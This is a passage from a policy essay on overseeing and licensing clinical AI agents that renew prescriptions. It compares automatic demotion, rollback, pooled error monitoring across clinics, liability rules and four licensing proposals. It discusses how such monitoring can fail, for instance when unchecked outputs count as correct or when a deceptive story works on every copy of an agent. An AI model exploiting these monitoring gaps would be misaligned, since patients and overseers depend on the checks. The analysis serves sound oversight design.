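The system returns a skill to closer supervision, without anyone's approval, as soon as the correction rate exceeds a separate limit or the agent's cases become too unfamiliar. To regain the higher level, the agent has to meet all of the conditions again. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion adds some reviewing time, whereas a late one can harm patients. Automatic demotion also doesn't depend on supervisors and hospitals, who are reluctant to act against a colleague.

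The requirement for improvement is harder to defend. An agent that needed no corrections in either window can't be promoted, because it hasn't improved. An agent can also pass by luck without improving. With windows of 100 outputs and a constant correction rate of 3 percent, this would happen about 42 percent of the time. The fixed limit is more useful, but Weber and Taneja don't suggest a value for it or for the window size.

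Demotion could also fail where it matters most, when an agent works alone. People see few of the agent's outputs at that level, and an unchecked output counts as one that needed no correction, so the correction rate could fall simply because people had stopped checking. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low rate may reflect a careless reviewer, and they recommend planting errors from time to time. A clinic would also have to calculate the rate only from reviewed outputs.

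The pilot doesn't test any of these rules. Each comparison used 40 to 60 prompts. A Qwen model wrote the answers, and a Gemma model scored them for qualities such as accuracy to the source and practical usefulness. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. The system then switched to a method that combines several answers, which raised the next-step score to 0.905 and restored the average.

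The pilot shows that one model can detect a change in another's scores and that a different technique can reverse that change. But no person rated the answers, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. No agent was promoted or demoted, so there is still no evidence that automatic demotion would protect patients from a declining agent.

### Restoring an earlier version

When an AI agent's performance declines, its operator can sometimes restore an earlier configuration, which programmers call a rollback. If the agent's errors tripled after Tuesday's update, for example, the clinic may be able to return to Monday's version within minutes. A surgeon's earlier performance can't be restored this way, and every remediation programme for doctors takes longer.

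Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if the agent itself has become worse. Weber and Taneja recommend a rollback in that case, but different responses when the professional's methods or the scoring have changed. If a clinic's patients have become older and sicker, or a guideline has changed, last month's version will do no better than today's.

Even when a rollback is the right response and the clinic and vendor have kept every part of the old version, the systems around the agent may have changed. If a laboratory now reports potassium in a new format, the old version might misread it. The update that caused the trouble may also have blocked a drug that turned out to be dangerous, so restoring the old version would make that drug available again.

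A rollback of the memory can erase facts as well as bad habits. Suppose a patient told the agent on Wednesday about a new allergy. If that fact is only in the agent's memory, restoring Monday's copy will delete it. The clinic should therefore keep facts about patients in their medical records, which a rollback doesn't change.

The clinic may also not know which version to restore. With a 5 percent sample, the alarm sounds more than four months after the errors began. An agent with weekly updates would have gone through about 19 versions by then, and last week's might be as bad as today's. If the clinic has saved them all, it can find the update that caused a sudden decline in at most five rounds of testing. It gives the same test cases to the middle version, then to the middle version of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A slow decline can't be traced to a single update, so the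 clinic would have to go back to the last version that passed a full assessment.

Restoring the old version does not help patients who already have the wrong medicine. In the example with a 5 percent sample, the agent has handled about 4,200 renewals that nobody has reviewed, and around 125 of them contain mistakes. Checking all 4,200 at three minutes each would take about 210 hours. The restored version can process the same requests again so that clinicians first check the renewals on which the two versions disagree. Among these, they should start with patients who are still taking the medicine and whom a mistake could harm most.

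Because the clinic has just seen evidence of a problem, it has good reason to approve each of the restored agent's renewals in advance until reviewers have seen enough cases to confirm that the problem is gone.

### Who covers the agent's work

When a doctor stops working, her patients still need care. After Shipman's arrest, a temporary doctor, or locum, took over his practice. Spiegelhalter and Best's chart for the practice had risen far above the alarm line, but it began to fall once the locum arrived. Hospitals cover for suspended doctors much as they do for sick ones, by asking colleagues to take extra shifts or hiring someone for a few months.

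Withdrawing an agent that handles 1,000 renewals a month would leave clinicians with about 50 hours of extra work a month, roughly a third of a full-time job. A clinic could probably manage that. A service with 10,000 renewals a month would need 500 hours, or three to four full-time clinicians, and might have to find them in a day. Utah and Doctronic can each end their agreement at any time, but patients who have come to rely on the service would still need a doctor.

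The shortage could be much worse if many clinics use the same model. When a doctor is suspended, colleagues usually remain fit to work, but a fault in a vendor's model may force every clinic using that model to withdraw its agent in the same week, and those clinics would compete for the same locums. Clinicians who had not handled a renewal for a year might also be slower and make more mistakes.

A clinic that can't cover the work itself may keep a faulty agent running because stopping it looks worse. This may even be right for a few days, since a patient who suddenly stops taking a blood-pressure drug can also come to harm. Closer supervision is often better than withdrawing the agent's permission completely. The agent can keep gathering information and preparing renewals while a clinician makes each decision, unless the fault also affects the information.

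If the clinic has to switch the agent off, it should first serve the patients who will run out of medicine soonest. To identify them, it needs a list of patients' renewal dates stored outside the agent. A two-week stoppage would leave about 470 requests waiting, and some patients would need a short supply to last until a clinician could review them properly. The clinic could also give the agent only as many patients as its own staff could take back, and occasionally switch the agent off for a day to test whether they can.

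## Licences for clinical AI and who answers for them

A clinic that switches off a faulty agent protects only its own patients, because the same agent may go on renewing prescriptions at a hundred other clinics. A licensing board can stop a problem doctor from practising anywhere in its state, and several groups have proposed that clinical AI should need a licence too. Utah's pilots stop short of licensing, because the state suspends its prescribing rules for one company at a time and for a limited period.

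### Four proposals

In November 2025, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the United States license generative AI much as it licenses doctors and nurse practitioners. Device approval suits a narrow tool from one manufacturer, such as software that classifies suspicious spots on the lung. But a clinical agent does many jobs, and one company may build its model, another may adapt it, and a third may supply add-ons.

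According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, the AI would first have to pass national examinations in defined competencies. It would then complete a supervised "AI residency" in accredited health systems. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow.

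Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a more definite entry test in *JAMA* in April 2026. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty examination. Bergman described to Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. Once the AI had passed the examinations, human clinicians would review its work on a set number of patients. It might then receive a licence to take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

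The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would license the company that operates the AI, not the AI itself. The company would need an L2 licence if its AI acts under a clinician who can intervene, and an L3 licence if its AI needs no clinician for individual cases. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a *Clinical AI Services Act* with almost the same text, as a member's draft for debate and not as official policy.

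The United Kingdom's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare would keep clinical AI under medical device law but add a probationary stage. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up the Commission. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the new stage to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. A new model would work under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe in real use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that this could happen in partnership with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

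| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero model act | UK Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | National tests of defined competencies | Human median or better on medical examinations | State benchmarks, insurance, a bond and a medical director | Requirements that depend on risk and benefit |
| Supervised period | Pilot in accredited centres | Clinicians review a set number of patients | Provisional licence, normally for two years; physician review if the state asks for it | Close supervision with providers that are ready for AI |
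| Scope | Listed functions, patients and autonomy | Defined tasks in one setting | Class of service and level of autonomy | Tight limits, then fuller authorisation |
| Renewal | Yearly retest and performance reports | Every one or two years | Yearly performance reports; state rules govern renewal | Continuous monitoring |
| Removal | Probation, compulsory changes, suspension or revocation | Licence lapses unless the office renews it | Fines, restriction, suspension or revocation | Stronger enforcement powers, including fines |
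| Deciding body | Ideally a federal board, with state medical boards handling discipline | A new federal office | A state licensing director with an advisory board | MHRA |

Bergman's entry test is stricter than the one for people, since half of all candidates score below the median and most of them still become doctors. A leading language model would probably pass it easily, and an examination score is less informative about a model than about a doctor, so most of the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised period. But a clinic with no doctors has nobody to supervise the agent. Bergman could reply that an agent leaves a complete record, which a doctor two hundred miles away can review. Remote review would catch many errors, but a doctor who sees only what the agent wrote down can't notice that a patient is unsteady on her feet.

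A yearly retest also fits doctors better than agents. If a company released a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done with its coding model, the retest would examine one version out of about 1,750. Bressman's plan adds reports on clinical performance, and Bergman's adds continuing monitoring, which would have to provide nearly all of the checking between tests.

### Easier to permit than to restrict

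The Cicero Institute argues that delay already hurts patients, because rural hospitals are closing and specialists are scarce, and that people will use AI for medical help regardless of the law. Its act therefore gives the state 30 days to decide whether an application is complete and normally another 90 to decide on the licence. If the state misses the second deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days, once a company official swears that it meets the minimum requirements.

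An agency that can block a product by ignoring the application has too much power, so a deadline is reasonable. But issuing the licence automatically when the agency misses the deadline is a poor penalty, because the risk then falls on patients, who didn't cause the delay. The act could instead require the agency to refund the company's fee, or let the company ask a court to order a decision.

The act makes it much harder to restrict AI. Any general rule that materially narrows what licensed AI may do needs the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, or six members, so any four can block it. The director must also find substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. The board has four clinicians, one representative of the public, and four experts in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. The governor can dismiss any member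 at any time without giving a reason.

The director can still suspend a single company without a board vote if its system gets worse. The two-thirds rule matters when a whole type of AI proves unsafe, such as when several companies' agents overlook the same drug interaction. The rule could also block basic precautions. Under the act, the director may require physician review of a company's first cases but need not, so a company could begin at L3 with no review. A general rule that a physician must approve every new agent's first 250 prescriptions, as Utah requires of Legion, would probably need six votes.

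The institute's best defence is that doctors might use safety as an excuse to protect their incomes. It compares AI to nurse practitioners and telemedicine, which also became established through supervised practice. The worry about self-interest is fair, but a temporary restriction would address it with less risk. The director could impose the restriction immediately, and it would lapse after six months unless a simple majority of the board confirmed it.

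Another clause weakens the provisional stage. The state can limit where a new service operates and how many patients it takes, but these limits don't apply to patients who consent and have a physician's referral, if they are terminally ill, have several chronic conditions or can't get timely care elsewhere. These patients may have no better option, but they are also the most likely to die from a mistake. It would therefore make sense for a physician to keep approving the AI's decisions about them after physicians stop reviewing its decisions about other patients.

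### Reactions and progress

Organised medicine in the United States has mostly resisted AI that acts without a doctor, including Utah's Doctronic pilot. The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist doctors rather than replace them.

The FDA has no settled policy on generative AI yet. The Cicero act defines autonomous clinical AI as a professional service instead of a device, in an attempt to keep it outside the agency's authority. But a state's definition can't change federal law, and under its own terms the act can't authorise what federal law expressly prohibits. The FDA could therefore still consider a state-licensed company's product an unapproved device.

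Penn LDI reported in 2026 that at least one bill in Congress would license AI to prescribe, and that states were considering more than 250 bills affecting AI. Bergman wants Congress to create the federal office and make its certification binding on the states, which would keep control of supervision and scope of practice. Bressman is more sympathetic to state experiments if states set clear standards and don't let developers choose the terms.

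The Cicero act would normally require a state to license any company that already holds an unrestricted licence for a similar service in another state. The state could refuse if the other state's rules protected patients materially less well, but its officials would have to prove this. Companies would have good reason to apply first in the least demanding state whose licences other states still accept.

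The British proposals have gone further with less opposition. The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA also opened applications for a third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing new approaches to regulation. This phase will cover the monitoring of devices in use.

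Doctors' and pharmacists' leaders welcomed the Commission's report, and so did two industry groups, ABHI and the BioIndustry Association, which want clear and predictable routes to market. They agree partly because the Commission had in mind AI that works under human oversight. Members of the public who joined its workshops treated that oversight as a critical condition, and the Royal College of Pharmacy wants AI to support professional judgement. These groups would find it much harder to agree on a proposal to let AI prescribe alone.

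### One doctor, many copies

A licence for an AI system covers every copy of it, whereas a doctor's licence covers one person, who makes her own mistakes. Suppose 100 clinics each handle 1,000 renewals a month, and one renewal in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake. If doctors do the work and err independently, patients are exposed to about 100 dangerous mistakes a month, rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130, and a typical clinic will have one.

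Now suppose that all the clinics use the same agent. It normally makes no dangerous mistakes, but each month there is a 1 percent chance that an update introduces a fault. The faulty version gets 10 percent of renewals dangerously wrong until the operator removes it a month later. The long-run error rate is still one in 1,000 (1 percent of 10 percent), but on average one month in 100 now has 10,000 dangerous mistakes and the rest have none.

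The second pattern is worse even though the average is the same. A local emergency department can treat one extra patient who has collapsed, but not a hundred in the same month. The danger is also likely to go unnoticed during a two-year provisional licence, because there is a 79 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 24) that no faulty month occurs. In that case, the company would apply for a full licence with a perfect record.

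Statisticians describe this with the correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 when one mistake tells us nothing about the next and 1 when all cases go wrong together. With N cases and an error rate of p, the variance of the number of errors is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical month departs from the average. For the 100,000 renewals, it is 10 when errors are independent. A correlation of 0.001 raises it to 100, and the correlation of about 0.1 in the faulty update example raises it to almost 1,000. The correlation hardly matters for a doctor with 30 patients a day, but it matters for a popular agent because N is very large.

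Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two reviewers each miss a certain drug interaction 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it in 1 percent of cases. That rises to 5.5 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10 percent if they always err together. A pharmacy whose checking software runs on the same model as the prescribing agent may therefore have much less protection than its staff believe.

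Using many copies of the same agent also helps people who want to misuse the system. Someone who lies to get a drug has to find a new credulous doctor each time, but a story that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on all of them, and he can post it online.

Doctors also share errors. They read the same textbooks and hear from the same drug companies, and many American doctors once accepted assurances that opioid painkillers rarely caused addiction. But doctors change their practice at different speeds, and some never follow the majority, so comparing their patients with other doctors' patients can reveal a mistake. That comparison can't be made within a region where every clinic uses the same agent. A licensing body could preserve it by limiting how much of a region's prescribing depends on one underlying model, or by requiring new versions to go to a few clinics first.

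### Evidence that counts for every copy

Copies of an AI agent share their errors, so evidence about one copy is also evidence about the others, whereas a hospital that investigates one surgeon learns almost nothing about its other surgeons. If one clinic finds that an agent misreads a new laboratory format, every clinic with the same configuration can act the same day, and one correction can fix every copy.

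This can offset much of the danger. In an earlier example, a clinic had to review about 220 renewals to detect that an agent's error rate had risen from 1 to 3 percent. The table compares 100 such clinics working separately with the same clinics combining their results, where each clinic reviews 5 percent of its renewals.

| | Each clinic monitors alone | All clinics combine their results |
|---|---|---|
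| Average time until the alarm | 4.4 months | 1.3 days |
| Renewals at all clinics by then | 440,000 | 4,400 |
| Mistakes by then | 13,200 | 132 |

If 100 clinics combine their results, they have no more mistakes in total than a single clinic would on its own. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of combined monitoring, because in practice some clinic would get an early alarm and might warn the rest. With the original settings, combined monitoring would set off about two false alarms a month, because the clinics together review 5,000 renewals. Raising the alarm threshold could reduce that to about one every two years, but would delay a true alarm by roughly two days.

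Slow reporting would waste the advantage. At 3 percent, the agent makes about 100 mistakes a day across the 100 clinics, so a week's delay in sending results allows about 700 more. The Cicero act requires companies to report performance data only once a year, so a fault that began the day after one report could cause 24,000 extra mistakes before the next. The act also requires companies to report injuries and near misses, which would probably reveal a fault this large sooner, but only if somebody connected falls in different towns.

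The benefit of pooling reviews across clinics is clearest for rare errors. Showing that dangerous mistakes occur in fewer than one renewal in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviewed cases with no such mistakes. A hundred clinics could supply these by reviewing 30 each, but a single clinic could learn little about such a rare error from its own 30.

Companies may prefer to keep bad results private, and clinics may not know which version they were using. A licensing body could solve both problems by making reports a condition of the licence. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models and the plans to correct them. The UK Commission wants people to be able to look up incidents with a particular device. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists another of the Commission's recommendations, a way to identify AI devices in use that includes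 version control. Version control matters most when results are combined, because averaging good results from Monday's version with bad ones from Tuesday's would hide the fault.

### Who pays when a patient is hurt

A patient tells the blood-pressure agent that she feels lightheaded when she stands up. The agent renews her prescription, and a week later she falls and breaks a hip. She can't know whether the model's vendor changed the model without notice, the company that built the agent wrote poor instructions, the clinic left a warning unread, or a clinician approved the renewal at a glance.

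Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for AI with a restricted licence or a higher-risk function. Developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy, for example in lower-risk work. The plan resembles medical training, where an attending physician is responsible for a resident's patients. It would also give the people who can stop bad decisions a reason to look for them.

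It also gives the developer a reason to keep a clinician nominally in charge. A clinician with too little time to check each renewal would carry the legal risk for a system she can't change. According to HTN, the UK Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff don't carry all the responsibility after deployment. A fairer rule would hold individual clinicians liable only for errors they had the time and information to catch.

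Under the Cicero act, the licensed company owes the patient a duty of care, as a doctor would, and must meet the standard of a reasonable and prudent human in the same specialty. She can sue the company without first finding out who caused the mistake. The company can then try to recover the money from its vendor or the clinic, which it is better placed to do than she is.

The act reduces this protection during the provisional period. If a company complies substantially with the law, the state caps damages for pain and other non-economic losses, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Damages for medical bills and lost wages have no cap. The institute wants to encourage companies to enter the market, and a new company may be unable to buy insurance without a cap. But patients would have less protection while the evidence about the AI was weakest. Retired patients would lose most,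 since they have no wages to claim. A public compensation fund, paid for by licence fees, could support new companies without limiting what injured patients receive.

Insurance designed for one doctor may also be too small. The act gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of suitable cover, although states must also consider the number of patients. Suppose a faulty update injures 40 people, each with a valid claim for $200,000, for a total of $8 million. The policy would pay at most $3 million, or only $1 million if the insurer successfully argued that one faulty update is one incident. The act also requires a bond, but the minimum of $50,000 would cover only a quarter of one claim. If the company had no other money, most patients would get little or nothing.

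Injured patients also need evidence. The act makes companies keep an unalterable copy of every version of their system for two years, including its weights and instructions, so that an auditor can replay a decision. But it exempts parts that the company can't access, and gives another company's general-purpose language models as an example. For many agents, the exempt part would be the one that made the decision. A small company can't easily force a large vendor to preserve old models. A licensing rule could help by requiring every licensed company to use vendors that preserve them, since a vendor that refused would lose all these customers at once.

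### Instead of the fear of losing a licence

A doctor who harms patients through carelessness may lose her income, her reputation and the work she trained for. An agent has no career to lose, and punishing its operator works only if people at the company respond by making the agent safer. They may decide the work isn't worth the money.

Suppose a company could prevent the 40 injuries, and their $8 million in harm, with a $2 million safeguard. If every injured patient received full compensation, the company would save money by installing it. If only one in ten did, because the others never learned that an AI had renewed their prescription, the company would expect to pay $800,000 and would save money by doing nothing. The law could change this by raising damages to more than two and a half times the harm, or by ensuring that more than a quarter of the injured patients were compensated. A decent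 doctor would tell patients when a review finds that an AI made a mistake in their care, and doing so would also help more of them get compensated.

Losing a licence could be a stronger threat to a company than to a doctor, because all copies of the company's agent would have to stop at once. The threat is less credible once patients depend on the service, because a regulator may hesitate to leave 100 clinics needing about 33 extra full-time clinicians overnight. The Cicero act requires a closure plan under which the company hands over patients' data within 72 hours, but its detailed requirements cover data and insurance rather than who will treat the patients. Regulators therefore need penalties they are willing to use, such as fines, a ban on new patients or a return to prior approval. Bressman and colleagues include probation and compulsory changes to the system for the same reason.

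A company that loses its licence might also transfer its model to a new company and apply again. A struck-off doctor would find it harder to reapply under a new identity. The Cicero act requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns a tenth or more of an applicant, but these would not reveal a revoked AI licence. The database of disciplined models would reveal it if entries included the owners and the underlying model as well as the product's name.

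Another possibility is to make one person answerable. The Cicero act requires every company with an L2 or L3 licence to have a medical director, a licensed physician who oversees its safety procedures. But under the act, holding the post doesn't in itself make the director liable for what the AI does. The act also bars other licensing boards from disciplining people in ways that restrict their participation in a licensed AI service, so it is unclear whether a medical board could act against a director who ignored a known fault.

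The argument for protecting the company's physician is that no sensible physician would accept personal liability for a million decisions she never saw. But she could reasonably answer for a few things she controls, such as stopping the agent when the alarm sounds and reporting faults honestly. If she could lose her medical licence for hiding a fault, at least one person at the company would have a doctor's fear of losing it, and some power to act on that fear.

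Doctors should not overstate what that fear achieves. State boards take serious action against fewer than one doctor in a thousand each year, and shame can lead doctors to hide their mistakes. An agent's operator can examine every decision and correct the agent directly, without needing it to care. This is an advantage when a problem appears in the records, but it helps less in cases nobody foresaw, where patients have had to rely on the doctor's conscience.

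### Should each hospital decide again?

American hospitals require more than a licence before they let a doctor operate, and Bressman and colleagues want them to treat AI the same way. A committee at each hospital would choose which of the AI's licensed functions to allow, monitor the results and switch the system off if the results were bad. Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a case where the vendor's good reports did not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

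National figures can hide a local failure. If an agent makes mistakes in 1 percent of renewals at 99 clinics and in 10 percent at the hundredth, perhaps because that clinic's records use different units, the combined rate is 1.09 percent, which is too close to 1 percent for anyone looking at the total to notice the problem.

The hundredth clinic could find the problem with a short trial in which it reviews the agent's first 50 renewals in advance and stops if it finds three or more mistakes. An agent with an error rate of 10 percent would fail this trial 89 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 1 percent would fail only 1.4 percent of the time. At three minutes per renewal, the trial takes two and a half hours. It is too small to measure errors that occur once in 1,000 cases, but the clinic can rely on the combined national evidence for those.

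A hospital gains nothing by retesting whether an agent can identify drugs that harm a foetus if the national body examined the same configuration. It does need a short trial to check whether the agent can read the hospital's laboratory results, and whether someone on its staff answers when the agent refers a patient at night. Companies may object that a national licence is worth little if thousands of hospitals can each demand their own tests, but that objection is stronger against repeating the examinations than against a short trial.

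A hospital should be able to narrow the national licence but not extend it. Using the agent may save the hospital money, so its managers could be tempted to let an agent licensed for renewals adjust doses too. They could also be tempted to make a local trial lenient, so hospitals should have to send the licensing body the results of all their trials, including any the agent failed.

Many places lack the staff for even this much. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a British charity that did research for the Commission, said in MHRA's announcement that the real test will be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI. The Commission proposes shared examples of good practice and a toolkit for providers to judge their own readiness. These would help a hospital with an interested doctor who has a few free hours, but not Bergman's rural clinic, which has no doctors.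 A larger hospital nearby could run the 50-case trial on the clinic's patients and take the agent's referrals afterwards. If no hospital agrees to take the referrals, the clinic isn't ready for the agent, even if the agent has a licence.
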